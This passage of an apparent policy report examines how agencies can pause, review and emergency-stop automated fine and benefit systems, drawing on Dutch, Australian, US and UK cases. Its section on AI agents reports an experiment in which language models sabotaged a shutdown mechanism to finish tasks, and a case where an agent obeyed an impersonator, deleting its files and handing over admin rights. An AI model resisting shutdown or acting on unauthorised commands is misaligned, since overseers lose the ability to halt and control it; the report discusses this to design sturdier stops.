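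6. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the pause continues and the case goes to a manager. If the manager also fails to decide by a fixed date, the fine lapses.

Parliament would have to change the law before the CJIB could stop the appeal period or let a fine lapse. Until then, the employee should tell the driver during the call that she also needs to appeal, and by what date.

The pause has to start when the person calls. Under the Staatscourant rules, the CJIB can require someone who phones about a payment arrangement to repeat the request online or in writing. That is reasonable when staff need details of the person's income. But if the pause began only with the second request, people who thought their call had settled the matter would again run up surcharges.

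A person who calls late may need her case moved back to an earlier stage as well as paused. Two parts of the CJIB's *Beleidsregel Inning Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (2018) show that collection staff have done both. When somebody lodged a formal objection to a bailiff's recovery, the CJIB told the bailiff to stop temporarily. When it learned that a court had appointed someone to manage a debtor's affairs, it changed the address and, where necessary, returned the case to an earlier stage. The driver would need the same treatment, to remove any surcharge added with a reminder sent during the dispute.

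#### Limiting abuse

Some people would call only to postpone paying. Delaying a €200 fine by four weeks costs the state about 60 cents in interest at 4% a year. If a check costs €30 in staff time, the pause costs about €31 in total. A wrongly fined driver who misses both deadlines owes €400 in surcharges. If the pause prevents both surcharges, it is worth its cost when about one caller in 13 was wrongly fined. If it prevents only the first surcharge of €100, about one caller in three must have been wrongly fined. For comparison, the CVOM annuls the fine in roughly one appeal in three, though not always because the fine was wrong. The estimate doesn't include money lost from people who would have paid without a pause but never pay after one.

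The agency can keep these costs down without making the first request difficult. It can allow only one pause per demand unless the person brings new evidence, as Italy does, and it can penalise forged documents. It should not penalise people for being wrong. A driver who misremembers when she sold her car has not abused the process, and a penalty would mostly deter people who cannot afford the risk.

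### What the reviewer needs

A pause only delays the demand, so it does little for the person if the reviewer just confirms the computer's result. The reviewer needs the power to cancel the demand, enough time to investigate, and evidence from outside the system. Someone must also have a duty to correct the record that caused the error.

#### Authority to cancel

An official who cannot cancel a fine or demand can only give an opinion on it. Officials had even less say under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, because the software cancelled payments without an official making the decision.

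Since June 2025, CJIB staff have had the power to waive traffic-fine surcharges that a person could not help incurring or that would be disproportionately harsh. By the end of February 2026, they had received 760 requests and granted roughly 390. Very few people ask, given that surcharges fall due on hundreds of thousands of fines a year. The power covers only the surcharge, so the driver who sold her car would still need somebody to cancel the fine itself.

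#### Time to look into the case

The CVOM must by law offer a hearing to people who appeal, but for years it often failed to because it lacked staff. From July 2017 the notices no longer told drivers that they could ask for a hearing. From August 2022 the CVOM no longer gave hearings as standard, even to people who asked. De Wilde and Nauta report that the court of appeal in Arnhem-Leeuwarden at first attached no consequences to these failures. In 2022 the court began to compensate drivers, and ruled that a staff shortage did not excuse the CVOM from organising itself to meet its duties.

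Reviewers should have more time now. If all of the CVOM's roughly 250 staff did nothing but assess appeals for 220 eight-hour days a year, they could spend about 50 minutes on each of the 530,375 appeals that drivers lodged in 2023, long enough to phone a garage and ask when it bought a car. The real figure will be lower because some staff do other work. An agency that expects reviewers to clear a case every five minutes is in practice making them rely on what the screen shows.

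#### Evidence from outside the system

The reviewer in the invented case should ask for the garage's purchase record or the date the driver's insurance ended, instead of checking the vehicle register again.

The driver also needs to see the evidence against her. The CJIB creates the officer's case summary only after an appeal. Drivers can view speed-camera photographs online, but they can usually get other photographs only by appealing and asking for them. A judge told de Wilde and Nauta that people often first see the photographs after going to court. If drivers saw them earlier, those who recognised their own car and the place might drop the dispute, and the others could explain exactly what is wrong.

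Evidence matters most before a step that is hard to reverse. Officials now consider whether it would be fair to impound a vehicle that belongs to someone other than the debtor before they take it. The CVOM often reassesses a fine on its own initiative once a driver has gone to court. This helps, but by then the driver has already lost one appeal and may have paid a deposit.

#### A duty to correct the source

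The CJIB's 2018 policy shows how an agency can fix one case without preventing the same problem in the next. If a person asked the CJIB to use an address different from the one in the population register, it could do so for that case. It then told her that the change applied to no other case and referred her to the population register for anything further, so the next fine would still have gone to the address in the register.

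There was a reason for this, since a collection agency should not be able to change a population register because of a phone call. But its staff could report the suspected error to the municipality and keep the case open until the municipality replied. The person would then have to explain the mistake only once.

Under the same policy, the CJIB handled complaints about its own procedures and forwarded complaints about the fine itself to the prosecution service or the police. Forwarding saves the person from finding the right office, but it does not protect her unless the case is paused while the complaint is being forwarded.

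### How people respond to a computer's mistakes

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may agree with the computer too readily. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) use "automation bias" to mean deference so strong that a person overlooks or ignores evidence that a system is failing. They selected 35 reviews of research on AI in government from 514 records and were surprised that few dealt with automation bias. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from other fields.

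Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

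Trained professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped in this study, although Zerilli and colleagues write that automation bias affects experts as much as novices.

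Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that training alone will not stop people from being misled by wrong advice.

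These experiments only partly resemble a fines office. Their participants saw errors often, whereas an official who checks thousands of mostly correct photographs may see a wrong one very rarely, and would probably be less alert as a result. But a reviewer who handles only disputed fines knows that somebody has objected, which gives her a reason to look harder.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) studied public decisions directly, in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants. People followed advice from an algorithm no more often than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because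 their experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair.

Reviewers who defer equally to a computer and a human expert may still defer too much to both, so this result does not show that they are independent. The invented driver faces the danger that an assessor will trust an official register, and she would face it even if a clerk had typed the entry by hand.

#### Making reviewers more alert

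Zerilli and colleagues found some support for cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that users have to think before accepting an answer. For example, a reviewer might read the driver's evidence and write down who she believes kept the car before the screen shows the register entry. People tend to like such systems less. There is also early evidence from simulated trials that judges are less inclined to defer to a tool when warned about its low accuracy, and that people use algorithms more critically when they have to answer for their decisions.

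Giving reviewers an extra task can also make their checks worse. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling exercise. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A fines office can create the same incentive if staff must write a page of reasons to cancel a demand but need only click once to uphold it. Both decisions should take about the same amount of work.

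Agencies need to measure whether reviewers catch errors, because the overturn rate can mislead them. Suppose that 360 of 1,000 disputed fines are wrong and that reviewers never cancel a correct one:

| Share of wrong fines that reviewers catch | Overturn rate | Wrong fines among those upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 36 of 676, or 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 180 of 820, or 22% |

Reviewers who miss errors overturn fewer decisions, and a manager could take the low overturn rate as proof that the system is accurate. The agency can test its reviewers by mixing files with known errors in with the ordinary ones and counting how many they catch. It should use invented people or closed cases for these files, so that the test doesn't affect anyone's debt.

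### Whether human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, and others require officials to have discretion or to play a meaningful part. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and he argues that requiring human oversight can do harm.

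His second point is that a government can answer criticism of a faulty system by saying that an official makes the final decision. This helps keep the system in use, and the official who failed to catch its mistakes takes the blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification and evidence before the agency adopts the system.

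Michigan's experience partly supports both Green and his critics. The state's unemployment agency later reversed almost half of the fraud findings that involved staff, so citing staff as a safeguard would have misled the public. But findings made by the software alone were wrong about twice as often. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much difference the staff made.

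Another reply to Green is that people in experiments on automation bias usually have to outdo a computer that has the same information. A person who checks a disputed demand can obtain information that the computer never had. The garage's receipt gives her new evidence, so she does not need to measure speed better than the camera or match number plates better than the software.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend dividing a task between people and machines according to who does each part better, and effectively barring people from interfering where the machine is clearly superior. This makes sense for measuring speed, as long as the camera is working. But treating the whole fine as the machine's output would be dangerous, because the name on the notice comes from a register that may be wrong. Officials also need a way to question even the speed measurement when footage contradicts it, as the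 M5 cameras show.

Green's argument is strongest where the rule itself is wrong. Members of the Australian tribunal could cancel Robodebt demands and consider outside evidence, but their rulings did not stop the scheme. A reviewer who finds the same error in several files therefore needs both the power to cancel those demands and a way to report the error to someone who can halt the rule.

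## Stopping part or all of a system

Cancelling one driver's fine leaves the link between the garages and the vehicle register broken. If that link has failed for many sellers, someone has to stop the fines that depend on it, usually before anyone knows how widespread the fault is.

### Choosing how much to stop

| What to halt | What keeps running | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One device or rule version | All other cameras and rules, and collection of fines already sent | An older version of the rule may take over with a fault of its own |
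| One data feed | Decisions based on the last copy of the data | The copy goes out of date and causes new errors |
| The sending of notices | Cameras, decisions and collection | Notices pile up and may miss a legal deadline |
| Collection | New decisions and notices | More people receive wrong demands |
| Everything | Manual work, and any surcharge that applies by law | Refunds and corrections stop too |

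Halting only the data feed could make things worse. If the feed is losing records of car sales from one group of garages, switching it off would lose the records from every garage, and many more former owners would get fines. An agency that halts the feed also has to hold the fines that rely on it.

When nobody knows the cause, the best first step is usually to stop sending notices. Every fine passes through that stage, and staff can still send a held letter later, whereas they can't take back one that has arrived. A short hold also costs little. If the average Dutch fine were €100, the 21,500 fines sent in a day would total about €2.15 million, and delaying them by a day would cost about €236 in interest at 4% a year.

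A long hold can make fines unenforceable. Dutch authorities normally have four months from the offence to send a fine, while police in England usually have 14 days to notify the keeper of a speeding car. The system should therefore show how many days remain to send each held notice.

A stop can also be too wide to survive a legal challenge. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A federal court suspended what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An agency that halts all its fines should record why a narrower stop would not be enough and when it will review the decision.

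An agency can do much of the work of stopping a system in advance. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), asks organisations to plan for full and partial shutdowns. For each, they should write down what would justify it, who would carry it out and how, and how they would make up for the outage. They should also check which other processes use the function they plan to switch off.

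### The parts of a system stop

Some older systems make decisions, print the letters and post them in a single overnight run. Stopping the run halfway could leave people with a fine on record and no letter. To avoid this, the agency first has to split the run into stages it can halt separately.

#### A queue and a gate

A holding queue is a list of finished decisions waiting, perhaps for 24 hours, to go to the printer. If somebody reports a fault during that time, the agency can stop the latest wrong notices from going out. Software can also compare each notice with other records during the wait.

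Each notice in the queue carries labels for the device, rule version and batch of imported data used to produce it. A separate program, the gate, checks these labels against a table of switches before releasing the notice. This lets staff hold every notice produced by version 14 of a rule, for example, while the gate continues to release notices from version 13 and all other rules.

The gate has to run separately from the software that makes the decisions, or one fault could disable both. If the gate loses contact with the table of switches, it should release nothing. According to Perez, chemical plants commonly use the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state.

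#### A circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker halts a process automatically when errors pass a set limit. Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his book *Release It!* (2007), as a way to stop a program from repeatedly calling a service that has failed. The names of its three states come from electrical wiring, so "closed" means that everything is running:

- Closed: notices go out and the software counts signs of error, such as appeals or returned letters.
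- Open: the count has reached the alarm level, and no notices go out.
- Half-open: a small trial batch goes out, and the result determines whether the breaker closes or opens again.

In ordinary software, the breaker moves from open to half-open automatically after a set time. This works when a program can easily check whether a call succeeded. But the software can count a wrongful fine as a success, because the letter goes out and the person often pays. For fines and other demands, the software should be able to open the breaker, but only people should be able to move it back towards closed.

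#### Recall messages, deadlines and a log

The gate has no effect on a bailiff who already has instructions. The agency has to send a recall message that identifies the case and tells the bailiff to halt or withdraw. The bailiff's system should reply that it has halted, that the step has already happened, or that it cannot find the case. Each message also needs a serial number, so that if an old instruction to seize goods arrives after the recall, the bailiff's system can recognise that it is out of date.

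If an agency gets no reply to a stop order, it should assume that the order has not been carried out. When a bailiff has not replied, for example, the agency should assume the bailiff is still collecting, and telephone. Perez found a similar rule from 1898 at London's Metropolitan Railway. Railways once used detonators, small explosives placed on the rail, to warn drivers of a stopped train ahead. Under the rule, a driver who heard the explosion but then saw no signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal.

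As in a case pause, deadlines have to move by the length of the stop. A notice waiting in the queue needs a new date, or its deadlines will start before anyone posts it. In the Netherlands, the CJIB already postpones payment for individuals under the noodstop. To do this for thousands of people at once, it would need to have a policy, and perhaps a change in the law, ready before a fault appears.

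The log should record who triggered the stop, when and why, which notices the gate held, and how each outside organisation replied. Without it, staff would later have to work out from memory whose deadlines to move.

### One stop, minute by minute

In this invented example, the vehicle register has been missing sales to one group of garages for 20 weeks. The fault causes about 20 wrongful fines a day out of 21,500 fines issued, or about 2,800 wrongful fines so far.

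| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | A complaints officer takes her third call from someone who sold a car to the same garages. She selects the vehicle-register feed on her screen, types a sentence about the calls and presses stop. |
| 09:13 | Banks, bailiffs and the police receive a message to pause all camera fines. It goes first because a seizure is harder to undo than a letter. The gate then closes and the deadlines freeze. Cameras keep working, and new fines join the queue. |
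| 09:15 | The officer's screen confirms what has stopped and lists the organisations that have not replied. The duty manager gets an alert. |
| 09:25 | The printing company says that 7,500 of the day's letters left with the post at 07:00. It holds the other 14,000. |
| 09:40 | The manager sees that the register shows no sales to these garages for 20 weeks. She keeps the stop in place and asks the garages for their purchase records. |
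| 10:50 | Staff match the purchases with the fines and find all 2,800 cases. Banks, bailiffs or the police are handling 140 of them. |
| 11:10 | The manager and a lawyer from another department agree to narrow the stop to cars that these garages bought. The agency withdraws its instructions in the 140 cases, and other fines resume. |
| 11:30 | The printing company removes 13 wrongful letters and posts the rest. The agency writes to the seven people whose letters were already in the post, telling them not to pay. |
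| 12:00 | The agency has confirmation for 137 of the 140 cases. Staff telephone about the other three and learn that a bailiff collected the money in one of them that morning. |

The printing company can remove the 13 letters only if each envelope has a code that its machines can read. Otherwise the agency would have to either reprint all 14,000 letters or post them as they are and send corrections. The agency's payment website should also show the seven posted fines as on hold, because people may pay online before the second letter arrives.

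Finding the cause will often take longer than it does here. National Highways in England took months to establish that its camera fault was national. If the agency in the example had taken that long, it would have had to choose between a narrower stop and letting some correct fines expire.

### Rules from machines and markets

The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, ISO 13850, requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action and that overrides all other functions. A person must then deliberately reset the stop, which allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it. For an automated decision system, this means a scheduled overnight job or a rebooted server must never release held notices.

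Another machinery standard distinguishes between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. Agencies usually need a controlled halt, because an immediate shutdown might also stop the program that records payments, and people who had paid would then appear to be in default.

A railway accident in Canada shows the danger of switching off something that is keeping a system safe. Perez describes how an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which cut off the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

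Share trading is a closer comparison because its software also sends out large numbers of instructions. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new trading software but missed one of its eight servers. The new software reused an old switch, which on the eighth server started a program the firm no longer used. That program sent huge numbers of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old program there too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff should have been able to halt the orders while they were still looking for the cause.

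EU rules adopted in 2016 require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. An agency would similarly need to know which version of a rule produced each notice. Compliance staff at the firm must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach, at all times, someone who does. DEWR, the Australian department whose lawyers warned that its software was cancelling payments unlawfully, had no comparable rule.

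The comparison is imperfect because cancelling an unexecuted order usually leaves the other side with nothing to undo, whereas an instruction to a bailiff may already have led to a visit, a fee or a blocked bank account.

### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, with little supervision. A benefits agency might use one to look up a claimant's wages, calculate a debt, write the letter and instruct a debt collector. An agent is harder to stop because its developer, the agency and a cloud provider may each control only a part of it. It may also have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that still take effect after it stops.

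An AI system might even resist being shut down. Perez reports an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with 13 language models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Most of them were more likely to resist when their standing instructions told them to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and resistance was much less common, at about 16%, in another team's tests with realistic and harmless tasks.

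Agents can also obey people who have no authority over them. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative rights. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it.

The remedy is to put the stop outside the agent's control. A language model only produces a request, such as "send this letter", and ordinary software carries it out. The agency can halt that software or withdraw the passwords and digital keys it uses, whatever the model produces. In a fines office, the agency could let an agent add notices to the queue but never open the gate or change the switches.

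The automated systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands would have stopped if anyone with authority had shut them off.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Thomas Herrmann studies how people work with technology at Ruhr University Bochum. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), he argues that people avoid an emergency stop if it causes an expensive interruption and an awkward restart. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial way around it.

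He proposes a third option, a temporary intervention after which the system resumes by itself. His example is the automatic brake in a lorry, which can react needlessly when cars join a motorway. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. With a button that suspended the brake briefly, they would not have to remember.

The temporary hold is a good idea for fines, but the automatic return is not. Forgetting to lift a hold on notices mostly delays income, whereas a forgotten brake can kill somebody. If the hold expired overnight, the wrong letters would go out in the morning. A caseworker should therefore be able to impose a one-day hold easily, and a manager should have to decide what happens when it ends.

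Herrmann also wants people to record why they intervened. If the records show that staff keep holding notices from the same camera, somebody should repair the camera. He acknowledges that nobody has built a complete system of this kind, so nobody has tested whether it makes people more willing to act.

People also fail to use stops that cost almost nothing, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence that the campaign helped, but reminding people that they may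 press a stop button costs little.

Even trained people with a clear duty to stop may carry on. When an aircraft's approach is unstable, the pilots are supposed to break off the landing. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report found that they do so only about 3% of the time.

### Who has stopped public systems in practice

The broadest evidence on public systems comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group that worked with the foundation Carnegie UK. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They found these systems by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They then examined 12 cases in detail, including Robodebt and MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people.

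Only three of the 61 ended during development and nine after a pilot, while 31 ended after governments had put them into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoria imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
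| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

That makes 147 factors, or about 2.4 per system. Government doubts about effectiveness contributed to half of the decisions, so agencies sometimes act on their own judgement. But among the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of an official review or legal challenge. The list has no separate category for complaints from affected people or for an internal stop procedure.

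Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Because they searched news reports, the list probably overstates the role of the press. They also did not compare these systems with others that stayed in use despite similar criticism, so the figures cannot show which kind of pressure works best.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, software that predicts burglaries, while the state was still testing it. Their review helped persuade the state not to adopt the software.

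Perez looked at a wider range of AI failures, including deepfakes and car crashes. He had two language models classify reports in a public database of AI incidents. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or about 80%. Companies, infrastructure providers, agencies and courts were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and an automatic cut-off inside the system was responsible for the other 32.

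In 632 of the incidents without a stop, one would have been possible but nobody had put it in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, and the other 126 lacked the technology. This split is uncertain because Perez classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. And a database of harm will contain few cases in which a quick stop prevented harm.

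### Who should be able to trigger a stop

Perez argues that a stop is as much a legal arrangement as a technical one. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require a stop function for some systems but leave open who may use it and on what evidence. For fines and benefit debts, no single office has both the earliest warning and enough power:

| Who | What they are well placed to see | Stop they could reasonably trigger | Main weakness |
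|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | An odd result in a file | One-day hold on notices from one device, rule version or feed | Sees only a few cases |
| Complaints office | The same problem in several cases | One-day hold on all notices and new seizures | Hears only from people who complain |
| Technical owner | Software changes and error logs | Any technical stop | May think the software is right because it follows its specification |
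| Ombudsman | Complaints and the agency's own files | Hold until the agency gives a reasoned answer | Usually has power only to recommend |
| Court | Evidence from both sides | Binding halt to an unlawful rule | Needs someone to sue, and is slow |
| Minister | The wider public interest | Everything, including a postponement of surcharges | May fear the cost or the embarrassment |

After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Limiting who can order a shutdown makes sense in a refinery, where an abrupt halt can itself release dangerous gas.

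A caseworker should be able to put a one-day hold on letters without permission, because a mistaken hold does little harm. Halting all collection, or a system that also pays people, can do more harm, so someone who understands the consequences should make that decision.

Letting the ombudsman order a hold would be the biggest change. In 2017 the Dutch tax authority was free to reject the National Ombudsman's advice on childcare benefit. If he could have ordered a hold, the authority would have had to defend its position before recovering more money. The objection is that an ombudsman does not answer to voters for lost revenue. Limiting the hold to, say, four weeks would meet much of that concern, because a court or minister could decide in the meantime.

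People outside the agency also need a way to start the process. Poretschkin and colleagues ask organisations to document how far a complaint can force a shutdown. An agency could promise, for example, that within a day of receiving three complaints with evidence of the same cause, it will either impose a hold or give written reasons for refusing one.

### One person to stop, two to restart

Under this proposal, any authorised person can stop the system alone, but two have to approve the restart. The restart needs a second approval because restarting too early sends out more wrongful demands, while stopping needlessly only delays some letters.

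If each of two reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a remaining fault and they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they read the same test report and trust the same engineer, the chance that both miss it could be close to 20%. Requiring two approvals also makes it harder to restart a system that is working properly. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of the time, independently of the other, at least one will refuse in 19% of cases.

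Requiring a second signature can make checks worse if each signer relies on the other, as DEWR's policy staff and lawyers did. The two signers should therefore check different things. An engineer could confirm that the corrected software produces the expected results, and a lawyer from outside the project could check a sample of those results against the law.

They should also use evidence, not a preset date, to decide when to restart. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Perez notes that each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had completed a specified list of corrections.

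The rule has a drawback that Herrmann's argument helps explain. If an accidental click leads to a long approval process, staff will become afraid to press the button. The person who triggered a stop should be able to withdraw it within ten minutes, with a note in the log. After that, two people should decide, and the agency needs a second approver on call at night and at weekends. With those conditions, the proposal seems worth adopting.

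### Mistaken stops, staff protection and drills

Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. One English train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. British railway rules punish people who use an alarm "without reasonable cause", but not those who were reasonably mistaken.

Holds on a fines system can be worthwhile even if most are honest mistakes. Suppose a needless one-day hold costs €2,000, mostly in staff time. If a justified hold reveals a fault ten days sooner, and the fault causes 20 wrongful €200 fines a day, the hold prevents €40,000 in wrongful fines. The agency would then break even with 20 mistaken holds for every justified one. It should still review each mistake.

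Herrmann thinks many employees will dare to reject a computer's result only if their organisation protects or even encourages them. A written rule should say that a stop cannot count against the person who made it if they acted in good faith and gave a reason. A manager who lifts the stop should also have to give signed reasons, because otherwise only the caseworker's decision would be open to criticism.

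People who raise an alarm also need to know that it has worked. In 2013 a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw little response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A caseworker who presses stop and hears nothing may not bother next time.

An agency can find many of these problems by running a drill. It could create a fine for an invented person, pass it to a cooperating bailiff, and then trigger a stop without warning on a Friday evening. Staff would measure how long after the stop the last notice went out, how many recall messages went unanswered, and whether the second approver answered the phone. They should also check that the invented person's deadline had moved.

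Someone then has to fix the problems the drill reveals. In May 2023, ten years after the Holland Park incident, about 100 passengers climbed out of an Underground train at Clapham Common. According to Perez, investigators thought a possible underlying factor was that nobody had applied the lessons from Holland Park.

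## Keeping public services running during a stop

Unlike a drill, which is over in an evening, a real stop may last for months. During that time an agency still has to collect taxes, enforce speed limits and pay benefits. How long it can manage without the automated system depends on whether the stop delays income or loses it permanently, and whether people are waiting for a bill or for money to live on.

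### Comparing the harm of continuing with the cost of stopping

Once staff know that a fault is real, they can estimate the harm it does each day:

daily harm = notices per day × share that are wrong × harm per wrong notice

Suppose that Dutch traffic fines average €100 and that a wrongful one does €150 of harm, counting the person's time and the risk of a surcharge. With 21,500 fines a day, the harm is about €3,200 a day if one fine in a thousand is wrongful, and about €32,000 a day if one in a hundred is.

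The agency then has to estimate the cost of holding back every fine. Assume the stop takes €5,000 of staff time a day. The state also loses interest, which is €236 on the first day and rises by €236 each day as more fines are held back.

| Stage of the stop | Daily cost of holding all fines | Share of fines that must be wrong to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About €5,200 | One in 600 |
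| 30th day | About €12,000 | One in 270 |
| After four months | About €2 million | Two in five |

The jump in the last row comes from the four-month limit for sending a fine, after which the state loses money that a shorter stop would only delay. The row assumes that people would have paid 93% of the correct fines, as they do now. England has a shorter limit for speeding notices, so fines there would start to be lost after two weeks of a full stop.

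Governments notice when income from fines is missing. Dutch traffic fines have risen by more than 220% since 1994, while prices rose by about 70%. De Wilde and Nauta report that ministers made some of these increases to close budget gaps.

The table leaves out road safety, which is harder to price. If the cameras keep working and the stop is short, speeding drivers will still get their fines, but a fine that arrives three months late probably does less to change how they drive.

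### Holding a fine but paying a benefit

During a stop, the safe default is to pause doubtful fines but keep paying doubtful benefits, so that people have the money while staff check the facts. The state may then have to wait for money that belongs to it, but it can borrow far more cheaply than a family that is about to miss the rent.

| What the software does | Safe state during a stop | Cost to the agency if the decisions were right |
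|---|---|---|
| Sends fines and tax demands | Hold new notices and freeze deadlines, but let people pay if they want to | Late income |
| Deducts debts from wages or benefits | Halt the deductions | Late income |
| Stops or reduces a benefit | Keep paying the last amount that staff confirmed | Overpayments, some of which it will not recover |
| Decides new benefit claims | Decide urgent claims by hand and pay the other applicants an advance | Some advances to people who do not qualify |

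If the agency keeps paying while it checks a claim, a claimant who turns out to be ineligible may owe several months' benefit. The agency can reduce this risk by telling her at once what it is checking and how much she might have to repay. Staff should still hold a payment if they have good evidence that the claimant does not exist, because no real person will go without and the money would be hard to get back.

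### Universal credit claims flagged by software

Whenever its fraud-detection software flagged a universal credit claim as suspicious, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to suspend the claim while it investigated. Universal credit is the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. In January 2024 a senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs that the department had dropped this policy because of feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*.

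The DWP also said that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. This was little help to claimants whose payments were suspended before that decision. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told Big Issue that a suspension could go on for months while the claimant was sending in evidence. The claimant could not formally challenge it either, because the department had not yet decided to close the claim. The suspensions he described came from the department's review team, so ending automatic suspensions solved only part of the problem.

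### Child benefit and the travel records

In March 2024, two months after Couling spoke to MPs, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a trial in which it suspended child benefit at the start of each enquiry. Most people lose this benefit if they move abroad, but HMRC relied on them to report the move, so it asked the Home Office to search airline passenger records for claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

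*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC handled travel records that it knew could mislead. The records included people who had booked a flight but not taken it, and left out journeys home by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first and dropped anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK, which removed about one match in eight. Of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC then suspended, 61% proved ineligible.

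HMRC extended the scheme in August 2025, but the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available. It considered the payroll check too difficult for temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Employees decided this at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. The Home Office search now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

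HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that by late July about 14,400 of these claimants had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The records were especially poor for Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of the UK and come home across the land border, and 744 of the 826 claimants there were eligible. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

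HMRC says its staff, not its software, suspended the payments. This made little difference to the families, since staff did so before asking them anything. For trips to most European countries, HMRC then sent the travellers a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

#### Whether it had to suspend first

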